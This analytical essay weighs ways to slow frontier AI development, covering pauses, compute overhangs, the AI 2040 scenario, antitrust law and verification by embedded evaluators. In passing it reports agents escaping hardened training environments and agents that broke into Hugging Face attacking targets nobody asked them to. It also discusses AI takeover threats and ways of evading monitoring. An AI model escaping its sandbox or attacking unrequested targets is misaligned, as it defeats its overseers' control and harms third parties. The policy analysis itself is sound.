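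Amodei argues that a six-week delay is substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thinks that safety problems slowed OpenAI by about the same amount in the autumn. If so, both companies will reach the next generation of models later, and the gap between them will change little.

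### Who can tell whether a company stopped

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, by a software developer who uses Anthropic's products, makes the most detailed case against the company's delay. The critic argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Meanwhile it kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. The critic also finds it suspicious that the company described the delay as a business risk before its shares were on sale and as evidence of responsibility afterwards.

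The new products are weak evidence that the delay is cosmetic. A pretraining run delayed from November to January affects models due months later, so this autumn's releases would have come out either way. The delay is also hard to check, which is a more serious problem. Archimedes, another commenter on the LessWrong post, suspects that Anthropic may have finished pretraining one generation of models and be spending the winter on their reinforcement learning, as it would have done without any safety concern. Everything Anthropic has published about the dates is also consistent with that explanation.

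Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the delay entirely, because a false statement in the prospectus could bring legal penalties. Even the Tech Trenches critic believes that the company moved something. Jacob Young, also commenting on LessWrong, expects that an employee would speak out if Anthropic used the announcement as cover for racing ahead. These arguments support the claim that Anthropic postponed a run, but they don't show how much research it lost, or whether the chips reserved for the run are idle, in use for safety work or running experiments for the next model.

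OpenAI's stops are just as hard to check, and outsiders learned of the two-week pause and the September restart only afterwards. During the stops, OpenAI found that its agents could escape from environments it had just strengthened, and Anthropic found faults in a tenth of its training environments. Critics who call the stops cosmetic overlook these findings. The stops did little to slow AI, but they gave the companies time to fix dangerous faults.

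Outside evaluators with access to the records of what runs on a company's chips could confirm when a training run began and how the company used the chips in the meantime. Both companies have agreed to admit embedded evaluators, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with them. But thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company is giving them the full employee-like access it promised, partly because each has intellectual property to protect. He also sees no explanation of how Anthropic would recognise that it could no longer build AI safely, which is the only condition under which Amodei says it would stop altogether.

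## What happens when the brake is released

When Anthropic starts its postponed pretraining run in January, it can use every algorithm its researchers have found and any chips that have arrived since November. At the growth rates used earlier, these add up to six weeks of ordinary progress. If Anthropic uses them all, its next model will come six weeks late but will be as good as if the company had always planned the run for January.

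This stored-up progress is the overhang, and the larger it is, the less of the gained time survives the release.

### What builds up

According to felipecalerof, an overhang forms in the layers beneath the one a regulator limits. Suppose a government forbids training runs above a certain size. Chip makers keep improving their designs and factories, so a run of any given size gets cheaper. Researchers keep finding better algorithms, so a given capability takes less compute. Both changes make a large run a better investment, so developers can raise more money for one when the ban ends. During the ban, developers can also keep collecting data and writing new training tasks.

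After a year of this, the first unrestricted run could be 4.5 times as large, with algorithms three times as efficient, and would make up the whole year's missed progress. That progress would not arrive quite at once, because the run would still take weeks or months and chips set up to serve customers may not work well for training.

What builds up depends on the brake:

| Brake | What keeps growing | What a developer can do on release |
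|---|---|---|
| Cap on single runs | Chips, algorithms, data, revenue | Start a far larger run with all the new methods |
| Cap on all research compute | Chips and revenue; algorithms and data more slowly | Move chips from customers to research |
| Minimum interval between models | All four | Put the saved discoveries into one model |
| Only older models for research | Chips and revenue; algorithms and data more slowly | Let its newest model do research |
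| Release freeze | All four, and capability as well | Sell a model far ahead of the last public one |
| Full halt | Chips, revenue, data from customers | Restart research with more and better chips |

The overhang can be very large under a rule that reserves chips for customers. In Gan's example, a company's compute grows tenfold in 20 months. If the rule has limited the company to using 5% of its chips for capability research and then lets it return to 50%, its research compute rises tenfold as soon as it reassigns the chips. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, research would run about three times as fast.

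Under the nine-month age rule, the overhang is the set of finished models that may not yet do research. In the earlier example, where the rule halves the pace of progress, AI's research ability doubles about every nine months under the rule. The newest model is therefore about twice as good a researcher as the one the company may use, so research by AI would double in speed on the day the rule ended.

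A full halt leaves less overhang than a cap on run size of the same length, because it also stops most work on algorithms. By the earlier estimates, growth in training compute accounts for 41% to 58% of normal progress, so if developers kept buying chips at the usual rate, a six-month full halt would leave an overhang worth 2.5 to 3.5 months of normal progress. Engineers who make existing models cheaper to run would add something to that, and so would academics.

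### Time inside the critical window

An extra year is more useful at some levels of AI capability than at others. felipecalerof uses the term "critical window" for the most useful range, when safety work achieves the most but AI is not yet capable of catastrophe. Researchers can then experiment on models that closely resemble the dangerous ones, and those models can do much of the safety research. Other risks have different windows, and the one for unemployment may open when AI starts to displace workers, because voters and politicians are then most willing to prepare for further job losses.

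Staying in the window longer also gives thieves more time to steal a model's weights and more companies time to reach the same level. The extra time helps only if people use it to prepare.

A simple example shows how much depends on timing. Suppose the window covers 12 months of normal progress. A halt stops capability growth, while chips, algorithms, data and money keep growing at their usual rates. When the halt ends, capability grows at twice its normal rate until it reaches the level it would have had without the halt.

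If a six-month halt ends just as the window opens, capability is then six months behind where it would have been. At double speed, developers catch up in six months and make 12 months of progress in that time, which is the entire window. They reach the dangerous level on the same date as they would have without a halt, but spend six months inside the window instead of 12. The halt has only moved six months of preparation from inside the window to just before it.

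If the same halt begins halfway through the window, the first half takes six months, the halt lasts another six, and the second half takes three at double speed, for a total of 15 months. If a brake instead halves the speed of progress throughout the window, the total is 24 months. An overhang of 12 months has built up by the end, but developers can't use it until they have left the window.

A long halt inside the window can beat all three. A 24-month halt that begins halfway through gives 6 + 24 + 3 = 33 months.

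Catch-up might be much faster than double speed, since a single large training run could recover a year of progress. The last column shows the extreme case, in which developers use the whole overhang at once.

| Brake | Months in the window, catch-up at double speed | Months in the window, catch-up in one jump |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| Six-month halt, ending as the window opens | 6 | 6 |
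| Six-month halt, begun halfway | 15 | 12 |
| Half speed throughout | 24 | 24 |
| 24-month halt, begun halfway | 33 | 30 |

If progress jumps when a halt ends, the six-month halt begun halfway gains nothing. The long halt still gives the most time, but ending it is the most dangerous, because the jump takes AI through the rest of the window and 18 months of normal progress beyond it. Safety researchers would have to finish preparing for those systems before the halt ended, without having seen anything like them.

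If progress runs at double speed after a six-month halt, a halt that begins after x months of progress inside the window makes the total time in the window 12 + x/2 months. The halt therefore adds the most time at the very end of the window, where the total is 18 months, but that is also where a small error about where the danger lies does the most harm.

### Shifting the curve or stretching it

felipecalerof makes the general argument with graphs of capability against time. A short, early pause shifts the curve to the right, but it is just as steep when it passes through the window, so nobody gains time there. Once the overhang is included, the curve is steeper than before and the pause has made things slightly worse. A slowdown that starts before the window and lasts until the end of it stretches the curve, so capability takes longer to pass through.

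An early pause does less harm the further it is from the window. In the example, the catch-up after a six-month halt covers 12 months of progress. If the halt ends with at least 12 months of progress left before the window, the catch-up is over by the time the window opens, and developers spend the usual 12 months inside it. On these assumptions, the six-month pause proposed in 2023, which is felipecalerof's main target, would have been useless rather than harmful.

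But this conclusion depends on full catch-up and on early preparation being worth less. Let s be the share of the stopped progress that builds up as overhang, and let v be the value of a month just before the window compared with a month inside it. For each month of an early halt, people gain a month worth v and lose s months inside the window, so the halt helps if

v > s

A ban on only large runs has an s near 1, so it helps only if early months are as useful as later ones. For a full halt, s is between about 0.4 and 0.6, so an early halt would be worthwhile if safety researchers could achieve somewhat more than half as much per month before the window as inside it. Work such as securing data centres or training inspectors may well meet that standard, but experiments on how a very capable model deceives people probably don't.

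Nobody knows where the window begins, and felipecalerof doubts that people would recognise it even from inside. This uncertainty is the main argument for slowing down instead of halting, since a long halt inside the window does so well in the example. If a government halts too early, it freezes AI at a level where safety work achieves little and stops learning where the window is. Slowing AI too early wastes less. Starting half speed six months of progress before the window adds six months of delay, but AI still spends 24 months inside the window, provided the government maintains the slowdown.

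A slowdown can also fail by ending too early. If the government returned to full speed halfway through the window, the first half would have taken 12 months and the second would take three. The total would be 15 months, the same as for the six-month halt.

felipecalerof's preferred limits can be tightened or loosened as evidence arrives, and he doesn't rule out combining them with a halt. Governments might slow AI as it enters the window, halt it there for a while, and then let it advance slowly again. The reason to resume is that preparation has diminishing returns. After enough time with the same models, researchers may have learned most of what those models can teach them.

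He also names four conditions under which a full pause could be the right choice:

- Harm rises very abruptly with capability. If a single step takes AI from harmless to catastrophic, approaching it slowly is of little use.
- Safety work gets only slightly more productive near the dangerous level. People then lose little by stopping early.
- There are no good warning signs of where dangerous capabilities begin. Pachocki's admission that he can't say which abilities will appear next comes close to this case.
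- Preparation takes so long that only a complete stop provides enough time. If it took ten years, AI would have to cross the 12-month window at a tenth of its normal speed, and few people would call that a mild alternative to a halt.

These are mostly factual questions that the evidence so far doesn't settle. Anyone confident that one of the four holds has good reason to prefer a halt, even if they accept everything felipecalerof writes about overhangs. He adds that new windows may keep appearing, or that one may never close, in which case AI would need a permanent speed limit.

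### Whether the overhang lasts

felipecalerof himself raises two replies to the overhang argument, both about chips. Chip makers improve partly by producing chips in volume, and large sales pay for new factories. If a five-year limit on research compute made AI improve more slowly, people might buy fewer chips, and chip progress would slow too. The overhang would then grow less each year. A six-month halt is too short for this to matter.

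The other reply is that compute is already scarce, as it has been at Anthropic. Chips no longer used for research would be used to serve customers, so few would sit idle.

The two replies conflict, because chip progress slows only if demand weakens, and demand doesn't weaken if customers take every spare chip. Chips that serve customers also remain part of the overhang, because a developer willing to lose the sales can move them back to research. felipecalerof offers no measurements for either reply and thinks it is hard to be confident about any of this.

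A slowdown builds an overhang more slowly than a halt does, because developers use part of the new progress as it arrives, but the difference can be small. In the example, a 15-month halt begun halfway through the window gives the same 24 months as half speed throughout. The overhang reaches 15 months under the halt and 12 under the slowdown.

A growing overhang also raises the risk of violations while the limits are still in place. As chips and algorithms improve, more companies and countries can afford to reach the forbidden level of capability. They also have more to gain from breaking the rule, because doing so would allow a larger jump in capability.

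In an essay on restraining AI capabilities, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, estimates how quickly a rogue developer could catch up with a paused leader. He uses a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with 10% of the leader's compute would need a little over two years, and one with 1% would need about four and a half. He expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have less compute for experiments, but AI systems doing research could speed progress up again.

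According to felipecalerof, a government with a large overhang can let AI advance faster or restrict the inputs that add to the overhang, by stopping new chip factories or controlling what academics may study. He considers such restrictions very costly. The government could also keep the brake on until progress stops on its own, for example because training runs reach a size at which communication between chips takes too long. Nobody knows when that would happen.

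A government can also lift restrictions gradually. If the permitted size of training runs rises a little each quarter, developers can't use a two-year overhang in one run. Carlsmith similarly favours standards that apply again at every new level of capability over a single pause after which the old race resumes. A gradual approach prevents a sudden catch-up only while the government can enforce the remaining restrictions, because they all end at once if an agreement collapses.

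### Building more compute and preparing to destroy it

The AI Futures Project has planned for such a collapse in *AI 2040*, a scenario it published in July 2026. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast, and describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready.

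Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the timetable. The two countries agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the most brilliant people, and those AI systems then spend years on alignment research. This is close to felipecalerof's slow approach followed by a halt. The blogger gives overhang as one reason not to wait much longer. If chips and algorithms keep improving for decades, a university's computers may be enough to train a dangerous AI, and neither country could then be sure the other was complying.

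During the slowdown, the plan holds back software but lets the two countries build far more compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a broadly sympathetic critique, explains why this could make AI safer. A developer with plenty of chips can use a very large model that reasons in readable text, whereas one with fewer might need a smaller, more efficient model that reasons in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read. Better algorithms are also likely to leak to secret projects, while new data centres are hard to copy or hide.

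The same chips are dangerous if the agreement breaks down, which is why Forethought compares them to dry tinder. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes a takeoff about five times as fast. At that rate, a takeoff that would last a year in 2030 would last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

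These figures depend heavily on the factor of five. If research speed rose with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, the year would shrink to five weeks in 2033 and about four days in 2040. Extending either rule over a 10,000-fold increase is speculative, and some research steps can't go faster however many chips a developer has. But even a takeoff of a few weeks would leave governments almost no time to respond.

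The scenario also creates a software overhang. Companies publish their new algorithms, and the countries in the agreement decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could immediately use all the forbidden ones. By then, many more companies and countries would also have enough compute to start their own takeoff.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. Forethought points out that if a takeoff is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster can hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented a fast takeoff, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the additional chips could create the danger the plan is supposed to avert.

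The remedy in *AI 2040* is to make the new compute easy to destroy. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says he wants the United States and China to return to roughly the compute they had before the agreement if it fails. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep working. If China caught the United States cheating, it could stop the messages and destroy the data centres without attacking American territory. Carlsmith also suggests building data centres where the other side can attack them if cooperation fails.

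One of Forethought's three doubts about this is that inspectors may confirm a violation too late. If a takeoff lasts days and confirmation takes several days, the cheating country may already have copied its models and algorithms elsewhere. It could also have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for holes in the monitoring.

Destroying the data centres might take too long as well. The cheating country could secretly disable the off switches and send troops to defend the sites. With more than two powers, deciding who can destroy what also gets harder. If only China can reach some of Europe's data centres, the United States has to trust China to destroy them.

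Forethought worries most about whether a government would actually destroy a cheater's data centres. The fear of retaliation that holds both sides back under nuclear deterrence would here protect the cheater, because China knows that if it destroys American data centres, the United States will destroy Chinese ones. That exchange would also leave China with a tenth as much compute as the United States, down from about half. The two countries would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, to prevent quick rebuilding. Forethought estimates that, by that point in the scenario, this would eliminate most of the physical economy, and expects enormous pressure on any president to wait.

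One possible fix it mentions is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would require governments to trust AI with weapons while they are still trying to find out whether they can trust it.

Forethought leans towards the reverse plan, at least to begin with. Governments would halt the building of chips and chip factories, and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. Less compute would be available if the agreement failed, but developers might have to give up readable reasoning sooner, and secret projects could copy more of the progress. Forethought isn't sure which plan is safer. Its main argument is that starting with software would be the easier mistake to correct. The coalition could still build more data centres later, although this would take time, while one that had spent years building them would find it very hard to tear them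 down.

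## Whether a cheaper brake is more credible

The plan in *AI 2040* works only if each government believes that the other would destroy a cheater's data centres. Milder brakes also depend on promises, but their supporters argue that people will trust a promise more if it is easier to keep.

People who call a cheaper brake more credible may mean that a company or government is more likely to adopt it, that they will keep it in place longer, or that outsiders can more easily check whether they do. A lower cost clearly makes adoption more likely. Whether it makes a brake last longer is uncertain, and a partial brake is harder to check than a halt.

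### What the companies have agreed to

The 2026 debate among the companies began in earnest on 12 September, when Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress. His first reason was that AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

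Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With today's models, he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

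1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

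Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also endorsed the call but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would only freeze releases, so the executives endorsed a slowdown without fully agreeing on what it would involve.

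Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out that Trump could veto any law the new Democratic Congress passes.

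Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Amodei. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. No frontier company has volunteered for anything like that, but Anthropic has already adopted its 14-day wait and postponed a pretraining run.

Less burdensome brakes are adopted more easily, but the ones adopted so far impose very little burden. A 14-day wait would hardly slow a takeoff, and a company's willingness to accept one is weak evidence that it would accept slowing to half speed.

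### When rivals agree to slow down

A company that slows alone may fall behind, so it would prefer its rivals to slow as well. But an agreement among them to slow down may break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts judge such agreements in two ways. Under the "rule of reason", a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But some agreements, including price fixing and naked restrictions on output, are illegal "per se", which means the court doesn't consider their effects.

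A court could treat a joint promise to slow AI as a restriction on output. If it found the restriction "naked", meaning that its only purpose was to limit production, the companies' safety reasons would probably not be a successful defense. Holland & Knight thinks a court would take a very different view of an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

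An agreement to slow AI training has no obvious legal advantage over an agreement to stop it, since halving the pace also restricts output. Companies could also agree not to develop a model with a certain dangerous ability any further until it passes specified alignment tests. Such checkpoints, which Holland & Knight discusses as one form the second step could take, still limit how competitors develop their products.

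The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's essay. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), four subscribers claim that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement, largely by publicly endorsing the essay on the day it appeared. They also claim that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, though they do not object to each company slowing down by itself. Public endorsements of a general idea seem weak evidence of a deal, especially since one endorser expected research to continue as before. A signed agreement with dates and limits would be much stronger evidence.

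Amodei had foreseen the problem and suggested in a footnote that the government could mediate or waive antitrust restrictions. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to keep out competitors.

A law that binds every company would avoid most of this difficulty, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about such laws. He argues that one of the basic functions of a state is to make private companies coordinate when they otherwise wouldn't. He also argues that a company whose mistakes could kill everyone should have to make at least as detailed a safety case as the operator of a nuclear plant. Without a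 law, companies can safely take only the steps they are willing to take alone.

### Revenue under a brake and under a halt

A developer that halts training can still earn income by selling its existing models and using its idle research chips to serve more customers.

Suppose the developer in Gan's example, which uses 45% of its chips for customers, earns $100 million a month from those customers and can sell any extra capacity, but only at half the usual price.

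| Rule | Chips serving customers | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| No brake | 45% | $100 million |
| Minimum of 70% for customers | 70% | $128 million |
| Halt, with all chips serving customers | 100% | $161 million |
| Halt, with research chips idle | 45% | $100 million |
| Halt, with nine tenths of all chips switched off | 10% | $22 million |

The prices in the table are invented, and extra supply might also force the developer to charge its old customers less. But the table shows that a halt doesn't necessarily cost more than a partial brake at first. The expensive kind of halt involves switching off chips. The AI Futures Project thinks countries might need to do this if they agreed on an international halt without preparing for it, because they would have no other quick way to be sure that nobody was training models.

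The larger cost is lost growth. If better models double a developer's revenue every year, its revenue quadruples after two years at full speed, doubles after two years at half speed, and stays flat during a two-year halt. The gap between the halt and half speed widens every year, so a company that tolerated a halt at first might oppose it later. Investors who paid for growth would probably object much sooner.

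How much a company loses also depends on where its customers can go. If only one company slows, they can switch to a rival with a better model. If a law slows every American company equally, the alternatives are mostly Chinese. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, American companies would probably lose revenue in a slowdown, but that revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese companies. The Chinese companies would be starting from a small base. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

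### How much delay a brake buys before it fails

A brake that costs less might survive longer, but it also achieves less each year. Let s be the share of normal progress that a brake removes, and let b be the chance in any year that it breaks down. The brake then lasts 1/b years on average, and each of those years delays AI by s years, so

expected delay = s / b

Slowing AI progress to half speed, with a 10% yearly chance of breakdown, gives an expected delay of 0.5 / 0.10 = 5 years. A halt with a 25% yearly chance of breakdown gives 1 / 0.25 = 4 years, so the partial brake is better in this case. If the halt's chance of breakdown were 15%, the expected delay would be 6.7 years and the halt would be better. Half speed gives a longer delay only if it breaks down less than half as often as a halt, and a brake that removes a fifth of progress has to break down less than a fifth as often.

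The rule measures the delay at the moment of breakdown. Developers can then use the overhang to make up part of that delay, perhaps half after a full halt and nearly all after a cap on the size of training runs.

Nobody has measured b, the yearly chance of failure, for a slowdown or a halt, because no government has tried either. One of the people behind *AI 2040* estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If the yearly chance is constant, it is 6.7%, and a slowdown to half speed would buy 7.5 years. A halt would buy less than that only if its yearly chance of failure were above 13.4%, or 76% over ten years. Another contributor to the scenario sees the 50% estimate as a reason to prefer its slow plan to a complete shutdown. By the s/b rule, that follows only if a shutdown would fail much more often or the time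 it bought would be less useful. He does think that people learn more about safety when models keep improving.

One reason to expect a halt to fail more often is that companies would gain more by cheating. A company that secretly ran at full speed would gain six months a year on rivals at half speed, and a full year on rivals that had stopped. But if the chance of breakdown, b, rises in proportion to this gain, halving the slowdown, s, also halves b, and both brakes produce the same delay.

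A brake can also fail for reasons unrelated to temptation, such as a new government that dislikes the agreement or a quarrel over trade or territory. Suppose such events have a 5% chance of ending any brake in a given year, and temptation adds 10% multiplied by s. Half speed then has a 10% chance of failing each year and delays training by 5 years on average, while a halt has a 15% chance and delays it by 6.7. With these assumptions, a stronger brake always produces more delay. For a partial brake to produce more delay than a halt, opposition has to grow more steeply than s, for example because companies would tolerate half speed but spend whatever it took to overturn a halt.

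Durability also matters less if people only need the brake for a short time. The next table uses the original rates, 10% for half speed and 25% for a halt, and assumes that breakdowns happen at the end of a year.

| Planned length | Expected delay at half speed | Expected delay from a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 years | 1 year |
| 3 years | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 10 years | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| No planned end | 5 | 4 |

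A partial brake does better than a full stop only if the plan is to keep it for about 15 years or more. Anyone who wants a year or two to finish a particular piece of safety work should therefore care more about how much a brake slows training than about how likely it is to last a decade.

The risk of secret projects is a better argument for slowing AI instead of stopping it. The member of the *AI 2040* team who compares the plan with a shutdown estimates a roughly 20% chance that, within the first ten years, a covert project overtakes the countries in the agreement or gets close enough to force them to speed up. Another member's median estimate is that a well-run Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. Suppose such a project starts two years behind and progresses at 30% of the normal pace. It would fall further behind an official frontier moving at half the normal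 pace, but it would pass a stopped one in less than seven years. A long halt therefore needs much better detection than a long slowdown, and the 20% estimate, which is for a plan that lets AI advance, would be too low for a halt of the same length.

### Why a halt is easier to check

If a company may use its chips only for customers, any frontier training run an inspector finds is a violation. Under a rule that reserves 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, the same run may be legal, so the inspector has to find out how much compute all such work used and which of it counts as safety research. Under both rules, the inspector also has to check that work described as being for customers actually is.

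Embedded evaluators are the main answer so far. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise to slow down and points to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. He says embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Six METR researchers have had this kind of access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico.

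Six people can read internal messages, attend meetings and ask engineers what a training run is for. They can't inspect every job on hundreds of thousands of chips, even with full access, which thezvi doubts they have. The AI Futures Project suggests having AI systems help with audits. Once an AI auditor had reported its findings, the company could wipe the auditor's memory so it couldn't pass on trade secrets.

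The group thinks employee interviews and whistleblower protection might suffice to check how a company divides its compute, if the penalties were harsh enough. A halt would again be easier to check, because most engineers would recognise a forbidden training run, while only a few people might know that research had used 9% of the company's chips instead of 5%.

To check percentages, evaluators need a compute account, a record of how many chip-hours went to each purpose. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which provide 73 million chip-hours a month, and reports that 70% of them, or 51 million, went to customers. If a chip produces a million tokens an hour, customers should have received about 51 trillion tokens. If the bills and usage logs show only 40 trillion, the evaluators have to explain the other 11 million chip-hours, which are 15% of the total and three times the share the company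 is allowed to use for capability research.

There could be an innocent explanation, such as chips that stood idle at night or a model that produces fewer tokens per hour than the evaluators assumed. The evaluators can use the account to decide where to look, but they still need records of which programs ran on the chips. The AI Futures Project mentions network taps, devices that monitor the traffic in a data centre, as a more direct check. The taps could expose customers' private data unless engineers find a way to protect it.

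Software can provide other evidence. Some chips have a protected area that can sign a statement about which program ran there, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that a claim about a computation is true without revealing the data. The AI Futures Project expects companies would find both hard to fake without physically tampering with the hardware in their own data centres, and it considers such tampering unlikely. It would not rely on software to verify an agreement between states, because a government can tamper with hardware or sabotage chips before delivery. A treaty would also have to deal with "dark compute", chips that inspectors don't know about.

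The strongest check would be a data centre that can run finished models but can't train new ones. The AI Futures Project calls the changes needed inference-only retrofitting, and in *AI 2040* these changes let countries set up a reliable agreement quickly. One approach would be to limit how much data groups of chips can exchange, because large training runs need to exchange far more than serving customers does. The technology isn't ready, and the project wants governments to fund it now.

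Retrofitting suits a halt best, but it could also simplify a partial brake. A government could have 95% of a company's chips retrofitted and let the company use the other 5% however it liked. Inspectors would then not have to sort the work on that 5%. They would still have to monitor the retrofitted chips, because the company could use them to generate training data for the others.

A small hidden violation may be worth more under a halt than under a limit. Suppose a company used half its chips for capability research before the restrictions and can hide 2% of them from inspectors, and that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute. Under a halt, the hidden chips raise its pace from zero to 20% of its former level. Under a limit that allows it to use 5% of its chips for research, they raise its pace only from 32% to 37%. The square-root rule probably exaggerates what a company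 can do with so few chips, since some experiments need large runs. But a halt with mediocre inspections could still tempt cheaters more than a limit that allowed everyone some research.

### Restraint as a stag hunt

Companies and countries also have to act without being sure what the others will do. Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, the game people often compare it to. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only together, and each prefers the stag as long as the others stay, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side would do better by rushing no matter what the other did.

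In his example, two countries could build superintelligence. If the first country builds it alone, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise that country leads the world. It considers its rival less careful, so it puts the chance of extinction at 60% if the rival gets there first. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%, and the resulting world is somewhere between one led by the first country and one led by the second.

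A country that rushes while its rival waits therefore adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. We can compare this with what the country gains by rushing if we score extinction as 0, a world it leads as 100 and a world its rival leads as 50. If both rush, we assume each is equally likely to finish first.

| First country | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 67.5 | 20 |
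| Rushes | 50 | 35 |

The first country should do whatever it expects its rival to do. Compared with rushing, holding back gains it 17.5 points if the rival also holds back and loses it 15 if the rival rushes. Holding back is therefore the better choice if the country thinks its rival is more than 46% likely to do the same, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma rushing would be better however likely the rival was to hold back.

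These results depend on how the country views its rival. If it scored a world led by the rival below about 11, it would prefer to rush even if it was certain the rival would wait. Carlsmith also warns that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush anyway. And because the right choice depends on what a government expects its rival to do, one that keeps insisting its rival will cheat can cause the race it predicts.

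A partial brake needs less trust than full restraint only if it also makes people a good deal safer, because it changes this game in two opposite ways. A country at half speed loses less if its rival cheats, since it may still finish first. But mutual restraint is also worth less, because half speed leaves more danger. Suppose a country at half speed has a one-in-five chance of beating a rival at full speed. If mutual half speed lowers the risk of extinction to 20%, each country needs to be only 36% confident that the other will comply. If it lowers the risk only to 30%, the required confidence rises to 51%, which is more than full restraint requires.

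### How far the American lead stretches

Most American objections to a slowdown are about China, which may not cooperate. If it doesn't, the United States would have to do what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", which means using up its advantage to do extra safety work.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are about six or seven months behind American ones, measured by public release. The real gap may be about two months longer, since American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do. Part of China's progress comes from following closely, which ChinaTalk calls "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind one another. Chinese companies can train on the answers of American models, buy older training tasks at a fraction of the price, and copy methods that American researchers have already shown to work.

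Without drafting, China would be 13 or 14 months behind. This estimate relies largely on calculations by IFP, which found that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones. Based on the past relationship between compute and capability, that should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months, which distillation seems to cut in half. ChinaTalk notes that there is little evidence for the effect of distillation and that other estimates vary widely.

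Suppose first that China keeps up its normal pace whatever the United States does. Any American halt or slowdown that lasts until China catches up then delays AI by the length of the American lead. If that lead is 6.5 months, a halt could last 6.5 months before China drew level. Progress at half speed could continue for 13 months, but it would delay AI by only half that time, which is also 6.5 months.

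A rival that has been following the leader also slows down when the leader does, because it has less to follow. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, which implies that China would progress at about 54% of its normal pace. If the United States ran at half speed instead, and this slowed China by half as much, China's pace would be 77%. It would then need two years to catch up, and the delay would again be 12 months. On these assumptions, the partial brake gains no more time than the halt but spreads it over twice as long. That leaves more time to negotiate with China, and American companies would still be improving their models when the lead ran out.

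ChinaTalk is more optimistic about limits on inputs such as compute or the use of AI in research. It expects them to reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it, partly because each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If the lead depends on the logarithm of the compute advantage, an American industry that gave up three quarters of its research compute would still have four times as much as China, and its lead from compute would shrink from 13 months to 6.5. The argument is weaker for severe limits. A cut from 50% of all chips to 5% would leave an advantage of 1.6 times, or a lead of about two months.

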